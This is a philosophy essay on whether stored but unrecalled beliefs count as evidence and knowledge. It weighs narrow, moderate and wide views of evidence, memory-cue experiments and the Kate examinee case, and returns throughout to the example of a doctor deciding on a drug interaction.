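The argument about content seems the weaker of the two. People lose the wording and detail of what they learn, but most beliefs do not have much detail. The doctor's belief that two drugs are dangerous together is already a gist, so a process that extracts the gist of an article may leave her with exactly that belief. Frise allows that some representations, such as those of well-memorized facts, may persist unchanged, but he thinks it would be odder to have a handful of stored beliefs than to have none. It is not clear why, since if memory preserves some contents and rebuilds others, people may simply have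 fewer stored beliefs than they supposed. The argument about endorsement is more troubling for representationalists, because it would apply even to a perfectly preserved representation.

Frise does not think that dispositionalists face this difficulty. They define belief by what a person is disposed to do, think and feel, so it doesn't matter to them whether memory keeps a belief or rebuilds it each time. He thinks they can also solve Goldman's problem simply. Ichabod believes q because he has a certain set of dispositions, including a disposition to find q supported by recollection whenever he considers it. Frise argues that the simplest explanation of why the belief is justified is that these dispositions justify it, whether or not his memory is reliable. Simplicity is a weak argument against reliabilists, who think that Ichabod's history affects whether his belief is justified. Frise also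 admits that no one can fully list which dispositions justify a belief, so his earlier complaint that nobody had said which ones count applies to his own proposal too.

He offers representationalists a substitute for stored belief. A person believes something in a derivative sense if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to think that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her most recent attitude to it was anything other than belief. Goldman's train passenger fails this test because it will not seem to him that he ever held beliefs about the landscape outside. While the doctor takes the patient's blood pressure, she does not, strictly speaking, believe that drugs A and B are dangerous together. She passes the test because, if someone asks her, she will form the belief again and it will feel like one she has had for years.

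## How much stored information counts as evidence

While the doctor takes a patient's blood pressure, her stored belief that drugs A and B are dangerous together may be entirely reasonable. But she has to decide whether drug A would be safe for this patient, who already takes B. The warning is strong evidence that it would not be, but is it part of her evidence while she isn't thinking about it?

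In a 1985 footnote, Feldman and Conee left open how much stored information counts as evidence. Feldman answered the question three years later in *Having Evidence*. As Perrine describes his account, Feldman started from a person's total possible evidence, which is all and only the information stored in her mind. It includes her experiences as well as her beliefs, whether or not she is thinking about them. She possesses a piece of this information as evidence only if it is also available to her and acceptable.

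Feldman wrote very little about acceptability, but Beddor shows why evidentialists need some condition of this kind. Clarence believes, without justification, that he will be president one day. If everything he believes is part of his evidence, then his evidence includes the proposition that he will be president. That proposition entails itself, so his evidence supports it as strongly as possible, and he is justified in believing it after all. Evidentialists would be arguing in a circle if they solved this by counting only justified beliefs as evidence, because they explain justification by the evidence a person has. This gap in the theory matters less for the doctor, since her warning came from a good article and is acceptable if anything is. Her case depends on whether the warning is available.

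### Three views

The main answers are these:

- On the narrow view, which is Feldman's, a person's evidence at a time consists of her occurrent mental states at that time, the ones she is thinking about or aware of.
- On the moderate view, which McCain defended in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Justification* (2014), a person has p available as evidence bearing on q if and only if she is aware of p at the time, or is disposed to bring p to mind when she reflects on whether q is true.
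- On the wide view, a person's evidence at a time is all the information she has stored at that time.

McCain's definition mentions two propositions because he thinks that having evidence means having it for or against something. The doctor's warning might therefore be available to her as evidence about one question but not about another. McCain also leaves open whether her evidence is her mental state of believing the warning or the proposition she believes. He and Perrine agree that this makes little difference to how much evidence she has.

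### Sara and the unreliable newscaster

McCain, following Feldman, used the case of Sara against the wide view. Sara is in her thirties and can recall many events from her childhood, some easily and some only with particular prompts. She also has a stored memory that it was raining on the third of March when she was three, but she could recall it only after years of training and psychological therapy, which she hasn't had. If this memory were part of her evidence, she would be justified in believing that it rained that day. She plainly isn't, and if someone asks her about the weather on that date, she should say that she has no idea.

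A defender of the wide view could distinguish support from basing and reply that Sara's evidence supports the belief that it rained, and she only lacks the ability to base a belief on it. That explains why she couldn't have a well-founded belief about the rain, but not why suspending judgment is clearly the right attitude for her. If her evidence supports believing that it rained, an evidentialist has to say that suspending judgment is unjustified, yet it would be odd to criticize her for suspending judgment.

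The wide view does a little better when the stored information counts against a belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidentialism*, a man justifiably believes that most television newscasters are reliable. Fifteen years ago, he learned from a trustworthy source that one of them, Mick Stuppagin, nearly always gets the news wrong. Both the testimony and the belief he formed from it are still in his long-term memory, but he can't recall either. When someone asks him about Mick, he reasons that most newscasters are reliable, so Mick probably is too.

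On the wide view, he is unjustified, because the testimony about Mick outweighs his general belief about newscasters. This is so even though he is blameless and might find nothing wrong however hard he thought about it. The entry notes that some people will find this counterintuitive. The verdict is less absurd than the one on Sara, perhaps because the man once knew better and anyone who remembered the testimony would correct him. Still, the wide view can't guide him, because he could follow it perfectly only by using information he can't access.

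Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, describes a tension that helps to explain why people disagree about such cases. We want a person's evidence both to connect her with the truth and to guide her. If only the connection with truth mattered, every true proposition would count as her evidence, whether or not she had ever encountered it. Considering only guidance would leave her evidence unconnected to the world. Counting the old testimony about Mick connects the man more closely with the truth but makes his evidence less useful as a guide. Dunn is willing to accept some loss of guidance because he wants a standard for evaluating people rather than instructions for them to follow. The doctor's case is awkward because we want to know which drug she should choose, and we may later want to know whether she chose well on her evidence.

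The wide view also depends on a person having a definite set of stored information. If Frise is right that people construct much of what they remember when they need it, years of therapy might add to Sara's memories as well as recover them. So her eventual recollection would not by itself show that the information had been stored all along.

### What people know while they sleep

The narrow view easily avoids these problems, since neither Sara nor the man is thinking of the buried information. However, it has trouble with information that clearly isn't buried. Perrine knows that he lives in China, that he is a brother and that the semester has just begun, even when he is dreamlessly asleep or absorbed in something else. But his occurrent mental states at such times don't support most of what he believes. If they are his only evidence, evidentialists who think knowledge requires justification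 must say that he stops knowing these things whenever he stops thinking about them.

Perrine calls this result absurd, and a version of it also applies to people who are awake. Beddor presents it as a worry about tacit knowledge, the many things a person knows without thinking about them. If this knowledge isn't part of her evidence, it has no bearing on whether her other beliefs are justified. Suppose the doctor concludes that a patient's headache is a migraine while thinking only about the headache and perhaps two or three of its features. On the narrow view, the years of medical training she isn't thinking about don't support her conclusion. She may well be unable to recall more than a fraction of that training at once, so thinking harder wouldn't fully solve the problem.

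Even a belief that has come to mind can be hard to justify on the narrow view. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone who considers whether George Washington was the first president of the United States seems justified in believing it right away, without first recalling a textbook or a teacher.

Feldman responded by distinguishing two senses of "know". A sleeping person knows her name in a dispositional sense but not in an occurrent one. Perrine objects that we have no other reason to believe in two senses. If we say that on Monday afternoon a woman knew the date of a meeting, and then find out that she was thinking about lunch at the time, we don't take it back or add that she knew it only dispositionally. Learning about a person's experiences sometimes changes our minds, but in those cases we had supposed that she acquired the knowledge through the experience. When we discover that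 she never had the experience, we conclude that she didn't know at all.

Feldman could reply that other verbs work this way. "She speaks French" can be true of a woman who is asleep, and it differs in meaning from "she is speaking French". But the comparison helps Perrine at least as much. English speakers distinguish speaking French now from being able to speak it, and they would correct someone who confused the two. They have no ordinary way to distinguish knowing one's name while thinking of it from knowing it while asleep, and they don't seem to miss one.

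Perrine then argues that the distinction would not help even if it were genuine. If knowing something dispositionally does not imply knowing it, the sleeper still doesn't know where she lives, and Feldman has only named the problem. If it does, she has knowledge without justification, because her belief still doesn't fit the evidence she has on the narrow view. An evidentialist who says this has to give up the principle that knowledge requires justification, and few would want to. Moon, in *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep*, finds a similar gap in Feldman and Conee's remark that stored beliefs are "dispositionally justified", since they never say whether being dispositionally justified is enough for being justified.

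In 1988, Feldman seemed most inclined to accept a moderate skepticism, on which people know less than they suppose. One way to soften this is to say that we are speaking loosely when we credit sleepers with knowledge. Moon tests this suggestion by comparing a sleeper with a door sensor. Someone may say that the sensor "knows" that we walked through, but will probably say no if asked whether it really knows. Most people will say yes if asked whether Fred really knows his own name while he is asleep, which is good evidence that we mean it literally. Moon adds that Feldman appeared to back away from the narrow view in his 2011 work with Conee. The view also has opponents besides evidentialism's critics. In *Evidentialism: Feldman on Having Evidence*, Shawn Graves (2014) argued that evidentialists ought to reject Feldman's account.

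Admitting stored beliefs as evidence does not fully solve the problem of the sleeper. Many evidentialists think that beliefs are evidence only because of their relation to other evidence, and that the ultimate evidence is always experience. Moon gives the example of Tim, a student who grasps for the first time that no proposition is true together with its own negation, and who is so excited that he lies down and falls asleep. At two o'clock he is sleeping dreamlessly and has no experiences. If his belief is justified then, and if only his present mental states can justify it, his evidence must exist at two o'clock. It cannot be an experience, because he isn't having any. It could be another stored belief, but that belief would also need support from an experience, and all his experiences are in the past. An evidentialist must therefore deny that Tim's belief is justified while he sleeps,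 allow past states to justify it, or accept some ultimate evidence other than experience. Until she chooses one of these, counting more stored beliefs as evidence does not explain why they support anything.

### Ray, Hal and the moderate view

McCain's view gives more sensible results in many of these cases. Perrine's knowledge that he lives in China can support his other beliefs while he isn't thinking about it, as long as he would recall it when he reflected on them. Sara's memory of the rain doesn't count as evidence, because she would recall nothing if she reflected on the weather that day.

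The definition also has to exclude what a person would work out on the spot. When Tom reflects on whether his factory has enough bolts, he may well be disposed to multiply and so bring the product to mind. *Evidentialism and the problem of stored beliefs* quotes a 1988 passage in which Feldman noticed that there may be things he doesn't yet know but would come to believe and have evidence for "for the first time" if he thought of them. McCain can exclude these cases because, like Feldman, he selects a person's evidence from information she already has. On this reading, "bring to mind" means recalling something stored.

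Perrine's first counterexample is about a person who can recall his evidence but usually doesn't. Ray is a racist and a leading scholar of child development. He has always believed that members of a certain race are unintelligent. In the example, studies he published early in his career conclusively show that children of that race develop certain skills more slowly than others. He remembers the studies and could summarize them if asked. But when he reflects on why he believes their conclusion, he almost always thinks of his racist reasons instead of the studies.

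On McCain's definition, Ray's memories of the studies are not part of his evidence for their conclusion, because he isn't disposed to think of them when he considers it. Perrine finds this very implausible. A court could reasonably call Ray as an expert witness because he has this evidence. His belief may well be unjustified in another sense, since he bases it on bad reasons, but that doesn't show that he lacks the evidence. McCain might reply that a lawyer would ask Ray about his research, which is a different question from the one Ray asks himself. That explains why the studies would come to mind in court, but not why they should stop being evidence for their conclusion when he goes home.

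The natural revision replaces the disposition with an ability:

- A person has p available as evidence bearing on q if and only if she is aware of p, or is able to reflect on whether q is true and to bring p to mind in doing so.

Ray's studies count because he has this ability, but Sara's memory of the rain is still excluded because she lacks it. McCain's informal remarks sometimes suggest this version, since he describes stored information as available when a person can recall it by reflecting on the topic.

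Perrine's next case is Hal, whose cognitive disabilities leave him with a very short attention span. He can't reflect on a question or follow a train of thought. He believes that his sister Monique lives in Nashville, and he has many memories of visiting her there. If someone asks where she lives, he consistently thinks of those visits and answers correctly. At the moment he is thinking about something else. The revised definition requires an ability to reflect, which Hal lacks, so it implies that his memories of the visits are not evidence for his belief. Together with the principles about knowledge and justification, it also implies that he doesn't know where his sister lives. But he does know, and many small children and animals also know things without being able to reflect on them.

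So Perrine weakens the definition again:

- A person has p available as evidence bearing on q if and only if she is aware of p, or would be able to bring p to mind if her attention were directed to q.

Hal can't direct his own attention to where his sister lives, but his memories come back when another person directs it for him, so he passes. Ray also passes, and Sara still fails. Perrine's remaining objection is the case of the sleeping bird watcher, whose belief supposedly has no other mental state to support it. If Perrine is right about that case, the wide view does no better than the moderate one, because the bird watcher has nothing else stored that could count as evidence.

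This last definition has a more immediate difficulty, because directing someone's attention to a proposition can jog her memory. Margo hasn't forgotten her childhood telephone number but can't produce it, though she would recognize it if she heard it. If someone directed her attention to the proposition that her number was 555-0142, her memory of it would come back. The phrase that makes the definition include Hal's memories therefore makes it include hers too. This implies that she already has evidence for the proposition, and so may be justified in believing it before anyone has mentioned it. Her case raised the same problem for dispositions to recollect.

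One could ask Margo only what her number was, without naming the answer. She would then recall nothing, which is the right result, while Hal would still think of Nashville if asked where Monique lives. But the line between a question and its answer isn't always clear. "Was it a number with three fives in it?" is a question, and it might be enough for Margo to recall the number.

### Effort, time and prompting

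Every moderate definition depends on what a person can bring to mind, but none specifies exactly what that includes. Sara can recall the rain if "can" allows years of therapy. Perrine counts her as unable, as most people would, but he doesn't say where inability begins. A fact might come back after ten seconds of hard thought or the next morning, or only after the person runs through the alphabet, looks at an old photograph or hears the first syllable. The encyclopedia entry only notes that evidentialists can develop accounts with different degrees of availability and amounts of reflection.

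The definition of evidence could specify how much effort a person may use to recall it. Let E(m, c) be the acceptable stored information that a person would bring to mind within m minutes of considering a question, given cues c. With no time and no cues, this is only what she is already thinking about, as on the narrow view. More time and better cues will generally add more, but E may still include less than the wide view does, because she might be unable to recall some stored information by any method. This definition requires choosing both a time limit and a set of cues, and it doesn't make any choice seem less arbitrary.

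Dunn faces a similar difficulty about perception and argues that the variation is harmless. He imagines sitting in his office and wondering what the temperature is outside. In one version, he is looking at an accurate thermometer outside the window. In another, he would have to shift his gaze slightly to read it. In a third, the nearest thermometer is in a colleague's office down the hall. The reading seems available to him in the first two versions, but less clearly so in the third. He also describes a juror who nodded off during a trial. We can say the juror's evidence includes what the witnesses said, because he could have heard it and jurors are supposed to listen. Or we can say he has very little evidence and is at fault for not having more. Dunn thinks both descriptions are useful and that the meaning of "available" should vary with the purpose of the inquiry.

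These examples are only an analogy for recall, because they are about acquiring information and the doctor has already acquired hers. But the proposal can be applied to recall too. A hospital reviewing a prescription that the doctor wrote in an emergency might count only what came to mind in seconds. For a routine appointment, it might count whatever she could have remembered in five minutes. This seems a reasonable way to run a review. It is less satisfying for the doctor, who needs one probability to act on. If one reviewer uses 0.02 and another uses 0.90, and both are correct by their own standards, she still doesn't know which drug her evidence favors.

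A supporter of the narrow view can explain why effort seems to matter. The doctor who could have remembered the danger with a moment's thought should have given it that thought. On this explanation, she did not yet have the evidence, and her failure was like failing to open a reference book on her desk. This accounts well for some of our criticism, but it is much less plausible when applied to everything a person isn't thinking about, because it implies that remembering one's own name is a way of gathering new evidence.

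Another problem is that a person can bring only so much to mind at once. Dunn discusses an example from Timothy Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. In the example, someone is in a position to know each of several propositions but knows only one of them. Together the propositions make a conclusion highly probable, though no single one does. Williamson thought it implausible to count all of them as her evidence, since she has no access to them as a whole. Dunn replies that she can be in a position to know each proposition without being in a position to know all of them together, and that at least some of them can still be evidence.

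The same thing can happen with memories. Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 100 (a probability of about 0.01) that two drugs are dangerous together. She has come across ten independent reports of patients who fell ill, each of which doubles the odds. One report raises the probability to about 0.02. All ten raise the odds to 1,024 to 100, a probability of about 0.91. Now suppose she can recall any of the reports but can keep only one in mind at a time. The definitions from McCain and Perrine apply to one piece of information at a time, so all ten reports count as her evidence, and together they make the danger highly probable. Yet however long she thinks about the drugs, she never considers more than a single weak report at once.

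One could count a body of information as evidence only if she can bring all of it to mind at once. Then at most one of the ten reports would count, though nothing determines which one. She could get around her limitation by writing down each report as it came to her, but it isn't obvious whether she would be using evidence she already had or acquiring it.

### Applying the views to the doctor

The table applies the views to the two difficult cases. Its figures are the probabilities of danger calculated earlier, 0.90 with the article taken into account and 0.02 without it. Drug A is the better choice only if the probability of danger is below about 0.036.

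| View | She would recall the warning if she considered whether the drugs interact | She has the warning stored but cannot bring it to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moderate, requiring a disposition | 0.90 if the question she is considering would bring the warning to mind, otherwise 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moderate, requiring an ability to reflect | 0.90 if reflecting includes asking herself about interactions | 0.02, unless later recall counts |
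| Moderate, allowing others to direct her attention | 0.90 | 0.90 if the wording may jog her memory, otherwise 0.02 |
| Wide | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The entry for McCain's own view is conditional because he relates evidence to a particular question. Suppose the doctor would recall the warning if she asked herself whether A and B interact, but she is instead asking whether drug A would suit this patient, and she is disposed to answer that by thinking about headaches. The warning is then available to her as evidence that the drugs are dangerous together, but not as evidence about whether drug A would be safe for the patient. She also knows that the patient takes B. So her evidence supports believing, at the same time, that A and B are dangerous together, that the patient takes B, and that drug A is probably safe for him.

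McCain could say that the conflict disappears once the doctor considers the three propositions together, since she would then be aware of the warning and it would count for every question. This is true, but she may never consider them together, and then her evidence fully supports prescribing the wrong drug. Requiring an ability instead of a disposition helps here, because a competent doctor can ask about interactions when she considers whether a drug is suitable, even if she is tired and would not do so today. Whether the warning counts as evidence then depends on how many intermediate questions her reflection may include. Allowing one obvious question about interactions seems fair. If she would reach the warning only by going through everything she had ever read about headache drugs, it is harder to say that it was available to her.

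If the doctor has tried and failed to recall the warning, whether it counts as part of her evidence depends largely on what would bring it back. If a colleague's remark that "some of these don't mix" would be enough, her case is close to Hal's, since he also needs another person to turn his attention to the question. If she would have to be told that A and B are dangerous together, her case is like Margo's, and it would be strange to say that her evidence already supported the sentence she needed to hear. Many possible prompts fall between these two, each revealing slightly more of the answer, and the moderate view offers no settled way to decide which of them to allow.

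## Facts a person knows but cannot recall at the moment

Psychologists have found that people often fail to recall information they still have. A small hint may be enough to bring it back. A doctor who cannot recall whether drugs A and B interact would therefore often be wrong to conclude that she never learned the answer or has lost it.

### Recall with and without cues

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) gave the classic demonstration in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. 929 high-school students from the Toronto area listened to a recorded list of words and then wrote down as many as they could remember. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged in categories of one, two or four words, and the recording named each category before its words. One list began with four-footed animals (cow, rat) and weapons (bomb, cannon). The students had to remember only the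 words, not the category names. At the test, half the students got a sheet of numbered blank lines, and the other half got a sheet listing the category names.

The students with category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The difference was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they recalled about 35 words on average and the other students recalled fewer than 16. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have had about the same amount in memory when the test began.

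Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether the students with category names had simply guessed better, since someone who reads "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering it. They used the list where the names made the smallest significant difference. Students who had the names wrote down 3.1 more words each, right or wrong. Judging by how often people think of the listed words when they hear the category, guessing would have made only about 0.16 of the extra words correct, but these students got 1.7 more words right.

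Everyone then took a second test with the category names in front of them. Students who had also been given the names on the first test averaged 21.17 words on that test and 21.20 on the second, so another attempt did not help by itself. Students who saw the names for the first time improved significantly on eight of the nine lists. They recalled words they had missed minutes earlier, without hearing the list again.

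When students recalled anything from a category of two or four words, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average, with or without the category names. The names led them to categories they would otherwise have missed, but did not help them recall more words from a category once they had reached it. A question such as "What should never be taken with drug B?" might help the doctor in the same way.

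Tulving and Pearlstone called information "available" if it is in memory and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it under the circumstances. The evidence Feldman calls available is closer to what they call accessible. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that we can't infer what is in someone's memory from what she can retrieve, but they did not claim that memory keeps everything. Even when given the category names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words on the list with 48 categories, and some of those words may no longer have been in memory.

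The experiment also doesn't show that the students had an unchanged record of each word. A student might have thought of one animal after another until "cow" seemed familiar, which would fit Frise's view that people construct much of what they remember. But "cow" would have seemed more familiar than "horse" only because she had kept something from hearing the list, which is all the doctor's case requires.

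In a later review, Koriat (2000) still treated the gap between what people have in memory and what they can retrieve as basic to the study of memory. He cited another experiment by Tulving, in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three attempts. What a person can recall therefore varies from moment to moment, even without new hints.

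### On the tip of the tongue

People sometimes feel strongly that they know a word they cannot recall. Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), produced several hundred such states by reading out definitions of uncommon English words and asking people for the words. Before the word came, people could often give some of its letters, its number of syllables and the position of its main stress, and they were more accurate the closer they were to recalling it. Someone who hears the definition of a sextant may be sure that the word has two syllables and starts with "s" but be unable to say it. According to Koriat and Lieblich's (1974) summary, Brown and McNeill proposed that long-term memory holds words and definitions in something like a mental dictionary; evidently, a person can retrieve part of an entry without retrieving all of it.

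These findings held up well. Alan Brown, a different psychologist, reviewed 25 years of later research in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991). He found that the experience is nearly universal, happens about once a week and becomes more common with age. It often happens with names of people and places. People often recall the first letter before the rest of the word, and about half the time they find the word while the experience lasts.

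Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. Such a feeling could be wrong, and in 1965 Joseph Hart introduced a way to check it. He asked people general-knowledge questions, and whenever they couldn't answer, he asked whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions where they had expected to recognize the answer, so their feeling of knowing carried some information about what was in memory.

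Koriat (1993) argued from three experiments that the feeling of knowing depends on how readily fragments of an answer come to mind when a person tries to retrieve it, rather than on detecting the missing item directly. On his account, wrong fragments can produce the feeling as well as correct ones. A person may also predict correctly that she will recognize an answer just because she knows the subject well. The doctor's sense that she has read something about drugs A and B is some reason to think the warning is in her memory, but it is far from proof.

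Even so, the feeling may be enough to change her decision. Suppose doctors have it three times as often about pairs of drugs that are dangerous together as about pairs that are safe. Her odds of danger then rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 0.058. Drug A is now worth about 3.65, compared with 6 for the alternative. She is conscious of the feeling, so it counts as evidence even on the narrow view. A doctor who can't recall the warning may therefore have good reason to avoid drug A whether or not the warning itself is part of her evidence.

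### Radford's examinee and Kate

The philosopher Colin Radford argued in 1966 that people can know things they do not believe. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) retell his example in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. Jean is quite certain he knows no English history. When someone asks him for the dates of certain events, he feels as if he is guessing, but many of his answers are right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, 1603. Surprised, he decides that he knew some English history after all. Radford thought Jean had known the date all along without believing it.

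The standard view is that knowing something requires believing it. David Armstrong defended this view by denying that Jean's case was clear enough to test a theory. Radford replied that perhaps it was clear, and the discussion largely ended in the 1970s.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel revived it with a new version of the example. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. The last question asks for that date, and she waits confidently for the answer to come. Then the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics and tries hard to remember the date, but she can't. She decides she has to guess and writes "1603".

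Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel put this story to passers-by on a University of Wisconsin campus. Each person read one story and answered one question. Of the 30 who were asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes. Of another 30 who were asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. However, when the question was whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes. The researchers suspect that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed".

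Four other stories gave results in the same direction. Across all five, 77% of answers credited the character with knowledge and 41% with belief. In one story, Ben, who is rather like the doctor, reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning he is enjoying his music and drives straight past his turning. In this case, 67% said Ben knew the bridge was closed and 50% said he believed it, a difference that is not statistically significant with groups of 30.

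To explain the pattern, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. A juggler can be capable of keeping six balls in the air even if she usually drops them. Similarly, if Kate wrote "1603" because of what she had learned, she is capable of getting the date right. For the moment, though, she lacks much of the usual tendency to rely on that date. They conclude that she clearly knows the date and is somewhere between believing and not believing it.

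### Whether panic hides a belief

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, agree that Kate knows the date but argue that she also believes it. On their view, knowledge requires only dispositional belief, which they define as information available to the mind. Kate stored the date when she studied, and her correct guess is presumably no accident. She is still disposed to recall the date, but her panic masks this disposition, just as packaging can keep a fragile glass from breaking when struck. People who deny that Kate believes the date may be thinking of occurrent belief, which she obviously lacks.

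Rose and Schaffer tested this explanation with new surveys. They first asked the same people both questions and found the original pattern again. Of the 28 who said that Kate knew the date, 18 said that she did not believe it. Then they changed how they asked about belief:

- When they explained that "believe" meant still holding the information in mind, even if Kate couldn't access it, 61% said that she both knew and believed the date.
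- In another version, they left the question alone but added Dave, who studied with Kate and is sleeping through the exam. They asked about his belief first, and 83% said that he believed the date while asleep. Then 47% said that Kate both knew and believed it. This was the most common answer, though just short of a majority.
- When they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, 55% said that she both knew it and was disposed to believe it.

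The explained question is weak evidence because it nearly defines belief as having information in storage, and the story makes it obvious that Kate has that. People may simply have accepted the definition for the survey. The version with Dave is better evidence because it does not define belief. But Dave would presumably give the date with confidence if someone woke him and asked, whereas Kate has already been asked and has failed to recall it.

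In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel gives a general reason for caution about masking, in which a person has a disposition that fails to show because something interferes. There must be limits to this excuse, because if it covered every failure, we could credit anyone with any disposition. Roughly, he would reject an excuse that makes the description useless for predicting what the person will do. A minute of panic seems a fair excuse for Kate, but it would be harder to excuse a doctor who has failed to recall a warning at every appointment for ten years. The survey evidence is also mixed. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and concludes that philosophers should stop assuming by default that knowledge requires belief.

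### From knowledge to evidence

For the question of evidence, it matters more that both sides think Kate knows the date. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Together, these claims give a simple argument that an unrecalled fact can be evidence:

1. Kate knows that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603.
2. Whatever a person knows is part of her evidence.
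3. Therefore the date is part of Kate's evidence, although she cannot use it.

The argument is valid, but few people have accepted both premises on the same grounds. Williamson holds that knowledge requires belief, and according to Rose and Schaffer he thought the case of the unconfident examinee was too unclear to overturn that view. He could therefore accept that Kate knows the date if Rose and Schaffer are right that she has a masked belief, but not on the grounds that knowledge is a mere capacity.

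A critic can object that Kate doesn't know the date during the last minute of the exam. She can't tell the right answer from a lucky guess, and if a classmate whispered "Are you sure it wasn't 1601?", she would have nothing to say. On this view she knew the date that morning and will know it again that afternoon, but has lost it for now. The reply is that in the afternoon she calms down and the date comes back, which wouldn't normally count as learning. If people lost knowledge whenever they failed to recall it, a man who briefly couldn't think of his neighbor's name would stop knowing it and then come to know it again with no new information. It is much more natural to say he knew it all along.

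This reply seems right, but the surveys support it less than they appear to. In the story Kate writes the correct answer, and people may be giving her credit for that, as the teacher will. If she had left the line blank, fewer might have said that she knew. Radford had an answer to this. He held that Jean knows because he remembers, and that his correct answers show he has retained what he once learned. On this view, Kate would still know the answer even if she left the line blank. The doctor can't produce the warning at all, so saying that she knows it requires this stronger claim.

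The claim that all knowledge is evidence is open to a more serious objection. Suppose that a classmate offers to pay Kate £10 if Elizabeth died in 1603, on condition that Kate pays £100 if she didn't. If the date is part of Kate's evidence, her evidence rules out every other year, so the probability of 1603 on her evidence is 1 and the bet is worth £10. But Kate thinks she is guessing. If she gives 1603 a probability of 0.2, the bet is worth

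0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78.

Kate should refuse it. If evidence is supposed to guide how confident people are, then the date is not functioning as evidence for her.

Williamson can reply that people cannot always tell what their evidence is. Kate knows the date without knowing that she knows it, so she can't see that the bet is safe. If she refuses it, she fails to do what her evidence supports, but she has an excellent excuse. This reply isn't ad hoc, because Williamson has independent reasons for thinking that we can be wrong about our own evidence. But accepting it makes evidence less useful. A doctor deciding which drug to prescribe gains nothing from hearing that her evidence supports the alternative in a way she can't detect, and that she will have an excuse if she chooses wrongly.

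One could instead count only the knowledge a person can use. If the story is as everyone supposes, Kate's stored knowledge of the date leads her to write "1603" and not "1588". She can use it to fill in the blank but not to decide whether to bet, so the argument's conclusion that she "cannot use it" should specify which task she can't use it for.

### Information that is accessible for some tasks

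Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose that we should always say for which purposes a person can access a piece of information. They begin with the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people are stumped, although they have known how to spell the answer, "dreamt", for years. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might well have thought that they already knew that. Elga and Rayo explain the difficulty by saying that the information was accessible for confirming how "dreamt" ends, but not for finding a word with that ending. Solving the puzzle makes it accessible for the second purpose too.

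A telephone directory has the same limitation. A reader can find Smith's number in seconds, but may have to read hundreds of pages to find out whose number is 545-3899. Early computer hackers therefore prized directories that listed the same entries by number.

A person may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Language models also show this asymmetry. If we simply say that Jack believes the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's mind has to include the circumstances in which each piece of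 information is accessible to him.

They record this in an access table. Each row lists a situation in which the person has to act and the information immediately available to her there. In Jack's table, the row for questions that give his neighbor's name contains her apartment number, while the row for questions that give the apartment number contains nothing relevant. The information need not be stored in memory as a separate item, but it must be available as soon as the person needs it. Someone can therefore have access to the fact that "dreamt" ends in "mt" without having stored that sentence. Tom, who would have to multiply 650 by 362 to learn how many bolts his factory needs, does not have access to the product.

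*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes Elga and Rayo's approach, which divides a person's information into separate states, from one that explains limited access by how the mind processes its representations. On the second approach, someone might have a single store of words and find "dreamt" hard to reach only because searching by last letters takes a lot of work. This may well be the better account of the mechanism, and Elga and Rayo can accept it, because an access table describes what a person can do with her information and is meant to be neutral about how her mind does it.

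Elga and Rayo's proposal suggests asking whether a fact is part of a person's evidence for the task she now faces, rather than whether it is part of her evidence in general. This removes the apparent paradox about Margo, who would recognize her childhood phone number but can't produce it. She has evidence for answering "Was it 555-0142?" but none for answering "What was it?", and she should suspend judgment until someone asks the first question. Elga and Rayo do not themselves offer a theory of evidence, and they explicitly refuse to say that a person believes whatever is accessible to her in some situation or other.

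McCain already relates evidence to a question, but his questions are about whether a proposition is true. They are too coarse for Jack's case, because the proposition that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H is the same whether someone supplies her name or her apartment number. Asking Jack whether it is true also gives him the name he was missing.

The proposal also applies to decisions. In a note, Elga and Rayo say that it is better to give each row of the table its own probabilities, and that a rational choice is one with the highest expected value according to the row for the situation the person is in. With the values used earlier, the doctor who would recall the warning if she considered whether the drugs interact has this table:

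| What the doctor is doing | Probability of danger | Value of drug A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "Do A and B interact?" | 0.90 | −89 | The alternative, worth 6 |
| Choosing a headache drug for a patient who takes B | 0.02 | 7.8 | Drug A |

Neither probability in the table counts as the real one. The table predicts that she will give a colleague the right answer at lunch and prescribe the wrong drug in the afternoon, as people sometimes do. It also implies that the prescription is rational when she writes it, because she is then in a different row. Many people will find that too lenient, especially a patient who learns that his doctor explained the same drug interaction at lunch.

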